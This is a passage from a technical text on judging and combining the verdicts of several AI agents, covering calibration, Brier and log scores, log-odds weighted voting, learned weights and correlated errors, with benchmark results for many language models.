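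An agent's settings also affect its performance. Artificial Analysis' *Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon* (2026) reports that the model scored slightly higher overall at its highest reasoning effort than at the next level down, but its score on a test of long professional documents fell from 33.4% to 28.0%. Tests should therefore cover the whole configuration of model version, effort level, instructions and tools. Neon was Google's fourth model in seven weeks, so a team that always runs the latest model will need a test it can repeat cheaply. Reusing a fixed set of old cases lets the team compare versions, and adding some new ones guards against tuning the agents to the old set.

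### Calibration and the Brier score

Accuracy is an average over many cases, but the decider has to settle a single one. An agent can help by stating how confident it is, provided it is *calibrated*, meaning that its stated confidence matches how often it is right. For example, about 70% of the verdicts it gives with 70% confidence should be correct.

The *Brier score* measures the quality of such numbers. For each of $N$ cases, let $p_t$ be the agent's stated probability that its verdict is right, and let $z_t$ be 1 if it was right and 0 if it was wrong. Then

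$$\text{Brier} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{t=1}^{N} (p_t - z_t)^2,$$

and lower is better. Suppose B, C and D each judge ten changes and each get seven right.

| Agent | Stated confidence | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| B | 70% every time | 0.21 |
| C | 95% every time | 0.27 |
| D | 90% on five, all right; 50% on five, two right | 0.13 |

An agent that always said 50% would score 0.25, so C's confidence is worse than no information. B is perfectly calibrated, but because it always says 70%, the decider can't tell which of its verdicts are good. D scores best because the decider can use its numbers to tell good verdicts from bad ones, even though D is less exactly calibrated than B.

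The Brier score is a *proper scoring rule*, which means that an agent gets the lowest (best) expected score by stating what it really believes. If it believes its verdict is right with probability $q$ and states $p$, it expects a score of $q(1-p)^2 + (1-q)p^2$. The derivative with respect to $p$ is $2(p-q)$, so the minimum is at $p = q$. The plain distance $|p - z|$ is not a proper scoring rule. Under it, an agent that is 70% sure its verdict is right would expect a score of $0.7 - 0.4p$, so it would do best by claiming 100%. Agents trained or selected with a rule like that will predictably be overconfident.

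Another proper rule, the *log loss*, averages $-\ln$ of the probability the agent gave to what happened. It penalizes confident mistakes much more heavily, and a wrong verdict stated with 100% confidence receives an infinite penalty. It suits cases where somebody will act on a stated 99% without checking further.

Consistent overconfidence is easy to correct. If C has always been right 70% of the time when it reports 95% confidence, the designer can treat its 95% as 70%, which improves C's score to 0.21, the same as B's. This correction can't make C match D, because C gives the same number whether it is right or wrong.

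Li (2026), in *Calibrate, Don't Curate*, fitted corrections of this kind to panels of models that had to pick the better of two answers, using half of the labelled cases for fitting and the other half for testing. On all four datasets, the corrected full panel had a lower log loss than the five most accurate models alone. In the largest panel, with 174 models, the loss was 0.006 instead of 0.013, a modest gain equivalent to giving the right answer a typical probability of 99.4% instead of 98.7%. The full panel does better because dissent from weak models helps identify the hard cases, and because a model that is right only 30% of the time on a yes-or-no question is as informative as one that is right 70% of the time, once the designer knows to reverse its answers. A low accuracy score is therefore not enough reason to drop an agent before working out the weights.

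### Knowing more and knowing when one doesn't know

An agent can know a great deal and still be bad at noticing where its knowledge stops. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* measures the two abilities separately, on 3,000 factual questions in fields such as law, health and software engineering. Accuracy is the share of all questions that a model answers correctly. The "hallucination rate" covers only the remaining questions:

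$$\text{hallucination rate} = \frac{\text{incorrect}}{\text{incorrect} + \text{partial} + \text{not attempted}}.$$

In November 2026, GPT-6.2 Astra ranked second in accuracy, behind Claude Fable 5.2, but at maximum effort it guessed wrongly on 59% of the questions it couldn't answer correctly. Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) reports rates of 50% for Claude Opus 5.5, 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon and 4% for the earlier Gemini 4 Argon.

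These rates aren't quite comparable, because each model's rate covers a different set of questions, and the ones that a very knowledgeable model misses are presumably harder. It is more useful to ask how often a model is right when it commits itself to an answer. The published figures allow a rough calculation, leaving partial answers aside:

| Model | Right | Wrong | Right when it commits itself |
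|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 68% | 22% | 76% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 58% | 5% | 93% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 48% | 2% | 96% |

The order reverses. Fable 5.1, since replaced by version 5.2, knew the most, but almost a quarter of the answers it gave were wrong. Which model deserves more authority depends on how much harm a wrong answer does compared with the good a right one does. Carbon comes out ahead of Fable 5.1 once the harm is more than about 0.6 times the good. A system can also use both models, passing a question to the more knowledgeable one when the more cautious one declines to answer.

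Accuracy and hallucination rate don't always improve together. Artificial Analysis (2026) found that the hallucination rate fell from 92% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 51% for GPT-6 Astra, while accuracy rose by only 4 points. Carbon's accuracy was 10 points higher than Argon's, but its hallucination rate was nearly three times as high.

AA-Omniscience tests recall of facts, and an agent that guesses at trivia might still be careful with a log file in front of it. A designer can check this directly by deleting the lines that settle the question from the logs in some test cases. Agent A should then report that it can't tell. If it gives a confident answer anyway, its confidence in the real cases deserves less trust.

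### Confidence as a way to choose between agents

*Knowledge Is More Than Performance* (Sheffer, Miron and colleagues, 2025) shows when it could work to settle a disagreement in favour of the more confident agent. Medical students and models answered medical multiple-choice questions alone before discussing them. The students rated their own confidence from 1 to 5. The models' confidence was the share of identical answers over five runs, so it didn't depend on self-reports.

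When a student worked with GPT-4-Turbo, the model was usually the better of the two. But on about 20% of the questions, the better agent had low confidence and its weaker partner was more often right. Switching to the partner's answer at exactly the right confidence levels would have added 7.3 percentage points of accuracy. For pairs drawn from three of the strongest models of the time (o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 4 Opus), the same ideal switching would have added 0.3 points. In groups of three, students who disagreed with both partners and were fully confident were right 87.5% of the time, against 68.8% for the partners, but a model that disagreed with two others was never significantly more accurate than they were, however confident it was.

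The models' confidence was somewhat informative, since answers they repeated more consistently were more often correct. But when one model was unsure, its partner seldom knew better. The confidence of such similar models shows how hard a question is but is little help in deciding which of them to believe. Agents A and B read different material, so they may be more like the student and the model than like two models with the same training and evidence. The designer can check this by sorting the test cases by A's confidence and comparing both agents' accuracy at each level. If B is more accurate whenever A's confidence is below some level, A should defer to B below that level.

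Repeated runs don't reveal consistent errors. If A misreads a field in the logs the same way every time, all five runs will agree and A will look certain.

Confidence that agents state during an argument is much less reliable. In *When Two LLMs Debate, Both Think They'll Win* (2025), language models debated each other and estimated their chance of winning. When the opponents were different models, the average estimate rose from 72.9% at the opening to 83.3% at the close, although two opponents' chances can't average more than 50%. Models told that their chance was exactly 50% still ended at 57%. Expecting to win a debate isn't the same as being confident in a fact, but *CRAwDAD* (2025) found something similar when two models debated questions about cause and effect. Their confidence never fell below 60%, and it didn't drop when a model defended its answer against criticism. In 577 cases,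 the first model to speak was more than 90% confident in a wrong answer, which the debate then corrected.

More confident arguments also persuaded the other model more often in those debates, though it is unclear whether the confidence score or the quality of the argument was the cause. A designer who wants to use confidence should therefore collect the scores before the agents see each other's answers, hide them from the other agents, and correct them against past cases.

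### Estimating accuracy without known answers

Sometimes nobody knows the right answers, even afterwards. Accuracy can still leave a trace in how often agents agree, because two accurate agents will agree more often than two poor ones. Suppose each agent $i$ answers yes-or-no questions with accuracy $p_i$, the same for both kinds of answer, and the agents' errors are independent. Write $a_i = 2p_i - 1$, which is 0 for a coin flip and 1 for an agent that is always right. Agents $i$ and $j$ agree when both are right or both are wrong, so their rate of agreement is

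$$g_{ij} = p_i p_j + (1-p_i)(1-p_j) = \frac{1 + a_i a_j}{2}.$$

With three agents there are three rates of agreement and three unknown accuracies. Setting $c_{ij} = 2g_{ij} - 1 = a_i a_j$ gives

$$a_A = \sqrt{\frac{c_{AB}\,c_{AC}}{c_{BC}}}.$$

In the release example, A would agree with B and with C on 66% of changes, and B would agree with C on 58%. The formula then gives $a_A = \sqrt{0.32 \times 0.32 / 0.16} = 0.8$, which is an accuracy of 90%, without using any known answers. In 1979, Dawid and Skene published a more general method that also allows different error rates for different answers. It alternates between estimating the correct answers from the agents' votes and estimating each agent's error rates from those estimated answers, until both stop changing.

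This method needs a large number of cases. With 500, chance variation in how often B and C agree would by itself leave the estimate of A's accuracy anywhere from 82% to 100%. With 5,000, the range narrows to about 87% to 94%, which is still a little wider than 500 cases with known answers would give. The method must also assume that most agents are better than chance, because three agents that are usually wrong can agree just as often as three that are usually right.

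Correlated errors distort the estimates much more. B and C both read only the code, so they are likely to miss the same problems. Suppose each is still right 70% of the time and A is unchanged, but B and C now agree on 80% of changes instead of 58%. The formula now estimates A's accuracy at 71% and B's and C's at 89%, so the best agent appears to be the worst. More data won't help, because the formula wrongly assumes that the agents' errors are independent. An agent with evidence that nobody else has is especially likely to be underrated this way, because the others all lack that evidence and so are likely to make the same mistakes.

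The designer can detect the problem by finding the correct answers for a few of the changes where B and C agree with each other and A disagrees with both. The false estimates imply that A is right in about 4% of those cases. A is actually right in 75% of them, so an engineer who investigated ten would almost certainly notice the discrepancy.

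## How to turn competence into voting weight

A designer who has measured how often each agent is right still needs a rule for combining their verdicts. If the questions are yes-or-no and the agents err independently, the best rule is a weighted vote in which each agent's weight is the logarithm of its odds of being right.

### The log-odds rule

Suppose agent $i$ is right with probability $p_i$, for safe and unsafe changes alike. An agent that is right 90% of the time calls 90% of unsafe changes unsafe, and 10% of safe ones. Its verdict "unsafe" therefore multiplies the odds that the change is unsafe by 9, and its verdict "safe" divides them by 9. If the agents' errors are independent, these factors multiply, so their logarithms add. Write $\pi$ for the share of all changes that are unsafe, and let $v_i$ be $+1$ if agent $i$ says "unsafe" and $-1$ if it says "safe". Then

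$$\ln\frac{P(\text{unsafe} \mid \text{votes})}{P(\text{safe} \mid \text{votes})} = \ln\frac{\pi}{1-\pi} + \sum_i v_i \ln\frac{p_i}{1-p_i}.$$

If half of all changes are unsafe, the first term on the right is zero. What remains is a weighted vote with weights

$$w_i = \ln\frac{p_i}{1-p_i}.$$

The side with more weight is always the more probable one, so no other way of combining the same verdicts is right more often.

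| Accuracy | 30% | 50% | 60% | 70% | 80% | 90% | 95% | 99% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight | −0.85 | 0 | 0.41 | 0.85 | 1.39 | 2.20 | 2.94 | 4.60 |

The economists Nitzan and Paroush published the rule in *Optimal Decision Rules in Uncertain Dichotomous Choice Situations* (1982), using the example of a firm whose department heads share a goal but differ in ability. Shapley and Grofman reached it independently in *Optimizing group judgmental accuracy in the presence of interdependencies* (1984). They then learned that engineers already had the mathematics, in work on pattern recognition and in a 1961 thesis on building reliable digital systems from unreliable parts.

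An agent's weight depends only on its own accuracy, so a designer can set it once and keep it when the panel changes. The agent's influence, however, also depends on the rest of the panel. In one of Shapley and Grofman's examples, two members are right 90% of the time and three are right 60% of the time. Either of the best two alone is right 90% of the time, an equal vote 87.7%, and the weighted vote 92.7%. In the weighted vote, the two best members decide when they agree, and the other three break the tie when they don't.

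Using the accuracies themselves as weights gives the best agents far too little say. With weights of 0.9 and 0.7, two agents with 70% accuracy would outvote one with 90% accuracy, although the 90% agent is more likely to be right. In Li's tests on RewardBench, a set of 2,985 pairs of answers judged by 104 models, weighting by log-odds picked the better answer 93.6% of the time, compared with 91.0% for weighting by accuracy and 90.2% for an equal vote.

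### Weights for the four agents

Agent A, at 90%, gets a weight of 2.20. B, C and D, at 70%, get 0.85 each. A therefore outvotes any two of them (1.69 combined) but loses to all three (2.54 combined). In the dispute over the release, B, C and D win and the change ships.

The table shows how often each rule gives the right answer. The last column uses the weights calculated for an A that is right 90% of the time, even in the rows where A is right only 75% of the time. A coin toss breaks ties in the equal vote among four.

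| Agents voting | A's true accuracy | Equal vote | A alone | Weighted vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 90% | 86.8% | 90.0% | 90.0% |
| A, B, C, D | 90% | 84.7% | 90.0% | 91.0% |
| A, B, C | 75% | 80.5% | 75.0% | 75.0% |
| A, B, C, D | 75% | 80.0% | 75.0% | 81.6% |

With three agents, overestimating A can noticeably reduce the group's accuracy. Compared with an equal vote, letting A overrule B and C lowers accuracy by 5.5 percentage points if A is actually right 75% of the time, and raises it by only 3.2 points if A is actually right 90% of the time. An equal vote is right with probability $0.49 + 0.42\,p_A$, where $p_A$ is A's accuracy, so letting A overrule the others improves accuracy only if $p_A$ is above about 84.5%.

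Both these accuracies are linear in $p_A$, so a designer who is unsure about A can use its average accuracy. Suppose A is equally likely to be 90% or 75% accurate. Its average accuracy is 82.5%, so an equal vote is the better choice. A score of 90% on 50 test cases is too little evidence to tell whether an equal vote is better, but the same score on 500 cases is enough.

With four agents, the estimate of A's accuracy hardly matters. The weights give every agent an equal vote and let A break ties, which is the best rule as long as A's true accuracy is between 70% and 92.7%. Adding D raises the group's accuracy by only one percentage point when the estimate of A is correct, but it also makes the group less sensitive to errors in that estimate. A designer can also skip the logarithms and give A a weight of 2 and the others 1, since any weight for A between 1 and 3 leads to the same decisions.

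Small tests cause another problem at the top of the scale. An agent that gets all ten of its test cases right has an estimated accuracy of 100%, and the formula gives it infinite weight. Li avoids this by giving an agent with $c$ right answers out of $n$ the weight

$$\ln\frac{c+1}{n-c+1}.$$

Ten out of ten then earns 2.40, and an agent with no test record gets zero.

### When one agent should decide alone

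A should decide alone if its weight is at least as large as the weights of all the others together. In terms of odds, the condition is

$$\frac{p_A}{1-p_A} \ge \prod_{j \ne A} \frac{p_j}{1-p_j}.$$

A's odds of being right are 9 to 1. B's and C's odds multiply to 5.4, so A should overrule them. Including D raises the product to 12.7, so A shouldn't overrule all three. An accuracy of 90% alone is therefore not enough for sole authority, because adding another agent can remove that authority even if A's accuracy stays the same.

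In an example from Shapley and Grofman, three members have accuracies of 55%, 60% and 70%, and the best rule is to let the third member decide alone. If the first member improves to 65%, the best rule becomes an ordinary majority vote with equal weights.

Enough weaker agents can also replace a strong one. It takes nine independent agents, each right 70% of the time, to match A by majority vote. This wouldn't work if they had the same blind spots.

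When the condition holds, the other agents' votes can't change the outcome. The designer can then stop running B and C on every release, though running them occasionally still helps to check whether A should keep deciding alone. Turkmen, Buyukates and Bastopcu (2026) proved in *Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model* that if a designer can afford only $k$ agents, the $k$ most accurate are the best choice when errors are independent.

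### Base rates, costs and stated confidence

The weights measure how strongly the verdicts favour one answer. The decision also depends on how common unsafe changes are and how bad each mistake would be.

Suppose an outage is eight times as bad as a needless delay. Shipping is then worthwhile only if the chance that the change is unsafe is below 1 in 9, or about 11%. If half of all changes are unsafe, and A objects while the other three approve, that chance is 41%, so the release should wait even though A lost the vote. If only 5% of changes are unsafe, the weights stay the same, but the first term in the formula is −2.94 instead of zero. The same votes then put the chance at just under 4%, so the release should go ahead.

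An agent's two verdicts can also deserve different weights. Say A flags 95% of unsafe changes but also flags 15% of safe ones, so it is still right 90% of the time when the two kinds are equally common. Its "unsafe" verdict has a weight of $\ln(0.95/0.15) = 1.85$, and its "safe" verdict $\ln(0.85/0.05) = 2.83$. With B, C and D unchanged, A's "safe" verdict should outweigh three "unsafe" verdicts from the others, but its "unsafe" verdict shouldn't outweigh three "safe" ones, at least when both mistakes are equally serious.

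The same reasoning applies to agents that state their confidence. Dietrich's *General representation of epistemically optimal procedures* extends the rule from votes to other inputs, including degrees of belief. If A is well calibrated and the two answers are equally likely beforehand, a verdict it gives with 60% confidence has a weight of 0.41, and B alone can outvote it. A verdict with 99% confidence has a weight of 4.60, enough to outvote B, C and D together. This is better than a fixed weight of 2.20 because A's authority then depends on what it finds in the logs. Weighting by stated confidence works only if A has no reason to exaggerate.

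### More than two possible answers

Many questions have more than two answers, such as which of four components caused an outage. Ai, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Majority Voting*, proved that with $K$ possible answers and independent errors, the best weight is

$$w_i = \ln\frac{(K-1)\,p_i}{1-p_i}.$$

The extra factor appears because there are $K-1$ wrong answers, so an agent's chance of giving any particular one is only $(1-p_i)/(K-1)$.

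With four components, A's weight is 3.30 and each of the others has 1.95. If A blames one component and B and C both blame another, B and C win by 3.89 to 3.30, and the component they name has a 63% probability of being the culprit. With only two possible answers, A would have won. Agents that err independently rarely pick the same wrong answer when there are three to choose from, so agreement between B and C is stronger evidence here than on a yes-or-no question.

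Ai and colleagues show the effect in a simulation of 10,000 questions with four agents, whose accuracies are 60%, 70%, 80% and 90%. When each question has two possible answers, an equal vote is right 85.1% of the time, well below the best agent. With four possible answers, the equal vote is right 92.6% of the time and the weighted vote 94.9%, both above the best agent.

This advantage disappears if one wrong answer is especially tempting. Ai and colleagues shuffle the order of the options, which spreads each agent's mistakes evenly across the labels "A" to "D", but two agents can still choose the same plausible wrong answer. If agents B and C would both blame the database whenever they are wrong, the question is effectively a yes-or-no question about the database, and agent A should overrule them after all.

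### Results with language models

Ai and colleagues tested the weights on three tasks, using panels of four models, each from a different family. In the first task, the models picked the better of two answers to a request in 56,380 cases from UltraFeedback. In the second, they answered 109,820 four-option exam questions from MMLU. In the third, they used 11,785 records from ARMMAN, an Indian health charity, to predict whether a pregnant woman or new mother would listen to at least ten seconds of the next automated health message.

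The researchers based the weights on estimates of each model's accuracy. They made these estimates without using any correct answers, by fitting them to how often pairs of models agreed. The table gives the results for the strongest model in each family: GPT-4o, Qwen2.5-14B, Llama 3.1 8B and Phi-4.

| Task | Equal vote | Weighted vote | Best single model |
|---|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback | 72.2% | 73.7% | 73.1% |
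| MMLU | 89.3% | 90.4% | 91.0% |
| ARMMAN | 85.2% | 85.8% | 85.3% |

Weighted voting scored 0.5 to 1.5 points higher than an equal vote, but on MMLU it did worse than the best model alone. This could not happen if the weights were correct and the models' errors were independent, so the estimated weights must have been wrong or the models must have shared errors. Ai and colleagues reply that nobody could have identified the best model without an answer key. That is true in their setting, but a designer who has tested the agents has the answers to the test cases and should use them to compare the weighted vote with the best agent before adopting weighted voting.

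The gains were largest for uneven panels. Swapping strong and weak models gave 16 panels for each task, and the weighted vote beat the equal vote in 47 of the 48. The biggest gain was on the ARMMAN task, where weighting raised the score of a panel of Phi-4 and three weak models from 70.1% to 84.3%. Four panels containing Phi-4 scored exactly 84.30%, so Phi-4 probably had enough weight in each to decide every vote alone.

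The one loss probably has the same cause. A panel that included Qwen2.5-14B, which is right about 85% of the time on this task, scored only 74.48% with the weighted vote, slightly less than with an equal vote. Two panels without that model scored exactly the same. Most likely, the estimated weights let GPT-3.5 Turbo or Phi-4-mini, the two weak models that all three panels shared, decide alone. A designer can guard against this by checking any agent that the weights let decide alone against a few dozen correct answers.

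These models are all far behind current ones, so current models may not show gains of the same size. The formula applies to any generation of models, but the estimates and the overlap in errors change from one generation to the next.

### Whether to keep weak agents

Li proves that adding a judge, however weak, never worsens the expected quality of the panel's probability when the accuracies are known and the errors are independent, because the weighted voting rule can always give the new judge a weight of zero. Under those conditions, removing weak judges only discards information.

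In practice, removing weak judges often improves accuracy. When Ai and colleagues combined all eight models, the weighted vote was less accurate on every task than with only the four strong ones. On UltraFeedback, accuracy was 72.4% with all eight and 73.7% with the four. Li's raw results show the same pattern. On JudgeBench, a set of 350 answer pairs with objectively correct choices, log-odds weights for all 38 judges gave 73.9%, while using only the three most accurate judges gave 80.3%. On RewardBench, all 104 judges gave 93.6%, and the best five gave 95.9%. Weak judges can lower accuracy because each one's weight is estimated with some error, and because many judges that share a mistake can outvote a few good ones.

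Li nevertheless recommends keeping every judge, because the full panel had the lower loss after the correction against known answers. But the corrected results are doubtful, so they don't prove that the full panel is better. On JudgeBench, the correction raised even the plain majority vote from 70.4% right to 100%. The correction only converts each vote share into a probability, so it can't distinguish between two questions on which the judges split the same way. A perfect score suggests that the correct answer had the same code in every case and that the correction learned to always give that code.

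A reasonable approach is to start with the few most accurate agents, add others one at a time, and keep each addition only if it improves the weighted vote on cases not used to set the weights. Giving unreliable agents less weight is a milder alternative to excluding them. In *A Judge-Aware Ranking Framework for Evaluating Large Language Models without Ground Truth* (2026), giving unreliable judges less weight narrowed the average confidence interval for the models' scores from 0.211 to 0.185. This helped most when there were few judges or few comparisons.

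Correcting the panel's probabilities is still worthwhile, even if it doesn't settle which agents to keep. Adding up log-odds makes a large panel look almost certain because every agreement is counted as independent evidence. In *A Jury, Not an Electorate* (2026), which weights a panel of language models without using known answers, the panel's average confidence was 99.1%, but its verdicts were right 76.9% of the time. The simplest correction is to multiply the sum by a number below 1, chosen to fit past cases. If both answers are equally likely beforehand, this doesn't change which side wins. The correction matters when the designer compares the probability with a threshold, such as the 11% for shipping a release.

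### Learning the weights as answers come in

A designer without a test set can start with equal weights and adjust them as results arrive. Littlestone and Warmuth (1992), in *The Weighted Majority Algorithm*, analysed a simple way to do this:

1. Give every agent a weight of 1.
2. For each question, choose the answer with the larger total weight.
3. When the correct answer arrives and the panel was wrong, multiply the weight of every agent that was wrong by a fixed number $\beta$, at least 0 and below 1.

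With $\beta = 0$, one mistake can remove an agent permanently. If at least one agent in a panel of $n$ never makes a mistake, the panel makes at most $\log_2 n$ mistakes, because each panel mistake eliminates at least half of the remaining agents. Real agents make mistakes, so $\beta$ should be above zero.

The algorithm comes with a guarantee that assumes nothing about independence, or even that agents have stable accuracies. Let $W$ be the total weight, which starts at $n$. Whenever the panel errs, agents with at least half of the weight were wrong, so $W$ shrinks to at most $(1+\beta)/2$ of its previous value. After $M$ mistakes by the panel, $W$ is at most $n\left(\frac{1+\beta}{2}\right)^M$. An agent that has made only $m$ mistakes still has a weight of at least $\beta^m$, and this can't exceed the total. Solving for $M$ gives

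$$M \le \frac{m\ln(1/\beta) + \ln n}{\ln\frac{2}{1+\beta}}.$$

For $\beta = 1/2$, this becomes $M \le 2.41\,(m + \log_2 n)$, the form given in lecture notes from Princeton University. If A makes 100 mistakes in 1,000 releases, the panel of four makes at most 245, whatever the pattern of errors. Panel size has little effect on the limit, which rises by fewer than ten mistakes with 64 agents instead of four.

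A limit of 245 mistakes is weak compared with the 153 or so that an equal vote would make if the errors were independent, but it is a worst-case guarantee that holds even if an opponent who knows how the panel will vote chooses the questions. Against such an opponent, no fixed rule can guarantee fewer than about twice the best agent's mistakes. Littlestone and Warmuth avoid this restriction by following the answer of one agent, chosen at random with probability proportional to its weight. With $\beta = 0.9$, the expected number of mistakes in the same example is then at most 119. *Optimal Prediction Using Expert Advice* (2023) later showed that the best possible random rule has half the mistake limit of the best fixed rule, apart from negligible terms. Release decisions seldom face such an opponent, so the random version is of little use there.

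Unlike log-odds weights, these learned weights keep diverging as long as one agent makes fewer mistakes than the others. The guarantee also covers a version that adjusts the weights after every question. In that version, with $\beta = 1/2$, A outweighs the other three together once it has made two fewer mistakes than each of them, which will probably happen within a few dozen releases. From then on A usually decides alone, and the panel's accuracy settles near 90% instead of the 91.0% that log-odds weights would give.

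If the agents' accuracies are stable, counting each agent's right and wrong answers and recomputing the log-odds weights from the totals is therefore better. The weighted majority algorithm is more useful when the designer doesn't trust the accuracies to be stable. It can also choose among rules as well as agents, since its guarantee applies to any pool of methods that give answers. The pool might contain the four agents, an equal vote, and an equal vote in which A breaks ties. That last rule makes about 90 mistakes in 1,000 releases if the errors are independent, so the guarantee is then relative to 90 mistakes instead of A's 100. Having two more methods in the pool adds fewer than two mistakes to the guaranteed limit.

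Both methods need the correct answer after each decision. An agent that blocks too many changes could therefore keep its weight if nobody replays the blocked changes and learns that they were safe. Littlestone and Warmuth also describe a variant that never lets a weight fall below a set floor, so an agent with a poor early record can regain influence if it later becomes the best one.

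## Shared errors, and settling a dispute by checking the evidence

Adding log-odds weights treats each agent's vote as separate evidence, which is correct only if the agents err independently. Suppose B, C and D judge the change safe because all three have read the same compatibility document, which lists an old file format as retired. The document is out of date, and A has found in the logs that some customers still use the format. Because B, C and D rely on the same source, their joint weight should be that of one agent, 0.85, instead of 2.54. A's weight is 2.20, so A should prevail.

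Even 0.85 is too high, because their 70% accuracy is an average over many releases, and the document was presumably up to date for most of them. Once the designer knows the document is wrong about this format, the three verdicts should get almost no weight.

A small amount of sharing is enough to reverse the decision. Suppose B, C and D all repeat one document in a share $s$ of releases and judge independently in the rest, and the designer can't tell which releases are which. The odds that a unanimous verdict from them is right are

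$$\frac{0.7s + 0.343(1-s)}{0.3s + 0.027(1-s)}.$$

At $s = 0$ this is 12.7, more than A's odds of 9. It falls below 9 once $s$ passes about 5%, so the three should outvote A only if they almost never rely on the same source.

### The effective number of votes

*Correlated errors* are mistakes that several agents make on the same questions more often than chance would produce. If agents $i$ and $j$ are wrong on shares $q_i$ and $q_j$ of the questions, and both are wrong on a share $q_{ij}$, the correlation of their errors is

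$$r_{ij} = \frac{q_{ij} - q_i q_j}{\sqrt{q_i(1-q_i)\,q_j(1-q_j)}}.$$

If two agents are each wrong on 30% of questions and their errors are independent ($r = 0$), they would both be wrong on 9% of questions. If they are both wrong on 17%, $r$ is about 0.38.

The *effective number of votes* is the number of independent votes that a panel is worth. For $k$ agents with an average correlation $r$, it is

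$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{k}{1 + (k-1)r}.$$

The formula comes from survey sampling. The average of $k$ independent votes has variance $v/k$, where $v$ is the variance of one vote. Correlation multiplies the variance of the average by $1 + (k-1)r$, and $n_{\text{eff}}$ is the number of independent votes whose average would have the same variance.

| Agents | $r = 0$ | $r = 0.1$ | $r = 0.39$ | $r = 1$ |
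|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 2.5 | 1.7 | 1 |
| 9 | 9 | 5.0 | 2.2 | 1 |
| 100 | 100 | 9.2 | 2.5 | 1 |

However many agents join, the number never exceeds $1/r$. The formula works best for agents that are roughly interchangeable, so in the release example a designer should apply it to B, C and D and leave A out. Averaging over all four would hide that only A has separate evidence. With $r = 0.39$, B, C and D have a joint weight of roughly $1.7 \times 0.85 = 1.4$, and A still prevails.

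### Programs that fail together

Engineers faced this problem long before language models existed. One way to guard critical software against bugs is to have separate teams write the same program, then run every version and use the majority output. Knight and Leveson's 1986 paper *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* tested whether such versions fail independently. Students at two universities wrote 27 versions of a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor missile, and each version ran on a million test cases.

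Twenty-three of the programs were right on more than 99.9% of cases. If failures had been independent, the programs' individual failure rates imply that two or more would have failed together on about 126 cases. They did so on 1,255 cases, including two on which eight programs failed. The students were told not to discuss the work, but they still made the same mistakes. Four of them, for example, compared the cosines of two angles instead of the angles themselves, which gives wrong answers in borderline cases when precision is limited.

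In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) gave the same specification to AI coding agents and tested the 48 programs that passed an entrance test. At least two programs failed together on 429 of a million cases, compared with the 115 expected if failures were independent. Voting still helped. A single program failed on an average of 387 cases, and a majority vote of three failed on an average of 131. Of the 17,296 possible trios, 11,844 never failed. The rest must have averaged about 416 failures each, slightly more than a single program, because voting removes hardly any errors when two of the three programs share a bug.

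Many of the shared bugs came from hard or ambiguous parts of the specification. Every agent on a panel reads the same question, so a vague question can mislead all of them even when their evidence differs.

The type of diversity also matters. Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, had twelve models write solutions to 224 programming problems. Voting among five solutions raised the share that passed every test from 88% to 91%, which is 44% of the gain possible if failures had been independent. When all the solutions came from one model, voting produced less than 30% of the possible gain. Using different models helped more than using different programming languages or prompts.

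### Nine models worth about two votes

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured how much AI judges' errors overlap. Nine models from seven families, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, judged whether the first sentence in each of 1,000 pairs implied the second, contradicted it or did neither. The average correlation of their errors was 0.39, so the nine judges were equivalent to 2.18 independent ones. The first five alone were equivalent to 1.96.

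The panel's majority was right 72.0% of the time, against 71.8% for the best single model. Kohli simulated judges that had the models' error rates on easy, medium and hard items but voted independently, and their majority was right about 94% of the time. All nine real models were wrong on 51 items, when fewer than one such item would be expected if their errors were independent. When the real models were unanimous, they were wrong 9.1% of the time, compared with the 0.02% expected under independence.

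Weighting the judges by accuracy barely helped, raising the score from 72.0% to 72.2%. The Dawid–Skene method, which estimates accuracy from the judges' agreement with one another, lowered it to 70.7%. Across four datasets, no stable method closed more than 11% of the gap between the real panel and the simulated one. A method that used the measured correlations closed 21% of the gap on one dataset but did worse than a plain vote on another.

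The reference answer in this study is the majority view of 100 human annotators, so an "error" sometimes means agreeing with a sizeable minority of them. Of the 51 items that every model got wrong, 36 came from the third of items on which the annotators disagreed most. If the models all read "contradicts" more strictly than most people do, their answers count as shared mistakes. But this can't explain the whole result, because the panel was still worth only 2.67 votes on items where at least 80% of annotators agreed, and 1.99 on a separate task with fixed correct answers. On that task the panel scored 92.7% and its best member 95.5%.

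Asking the models to reason step by step raised the correlation slightly, to 0.46. Newer models may not be more independent either. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared over 350 models and found that the more accurate two models are, the more their errors overlap, even when they come from different companies. This overlap can also distort tests of agents. When Kim and colleagues used one model's answers as the answer key, the results overstated the accuracy of weaker models because shared mistakes were marked as correct.

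### When agreement is good evidence

*LLMs as a Jury* (Liu, 2026) seems to contradict Kohli. In its main experiment, Qwen3-235B wrote 12 candidate solutions to each problem. Four models from different companies, including Qwen itself, then solved the problem separately, and the candidate whose answer had the most support among the four won. The table compares this method with other ways of choosing from the same 12 candidates.

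| Method of choosing | Competition maths (30 problems) | Olympiad problems (674) | Graduate science (198) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most common answer among the 12 | 36.7% | 65.4% | 33.3% |
| One model scores each candidate | 30.0% | 62.2% | 26.3% |
| Agreement across four models | 56.7% | 72.6% | 35.9% |
| Perfect choice | 56.7% | 79.1% | 53.0% |

Liu's models weren't more independent than Kohli's. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.47, which makes four of them worth about 1.7 votes.

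Part of the explanation is that the two studies use different baselines. Liu's panel beat a model that was scoring its own work, while Kohli's panel did worse than an ideal panel and its own best member. Liu also accepts that a vote doesn't beat the strongest member when the members differ greatly in strength. So a designer who has tested the agents and found one clearly better can't conclude from Liu's result that a vote would outperform that agent.

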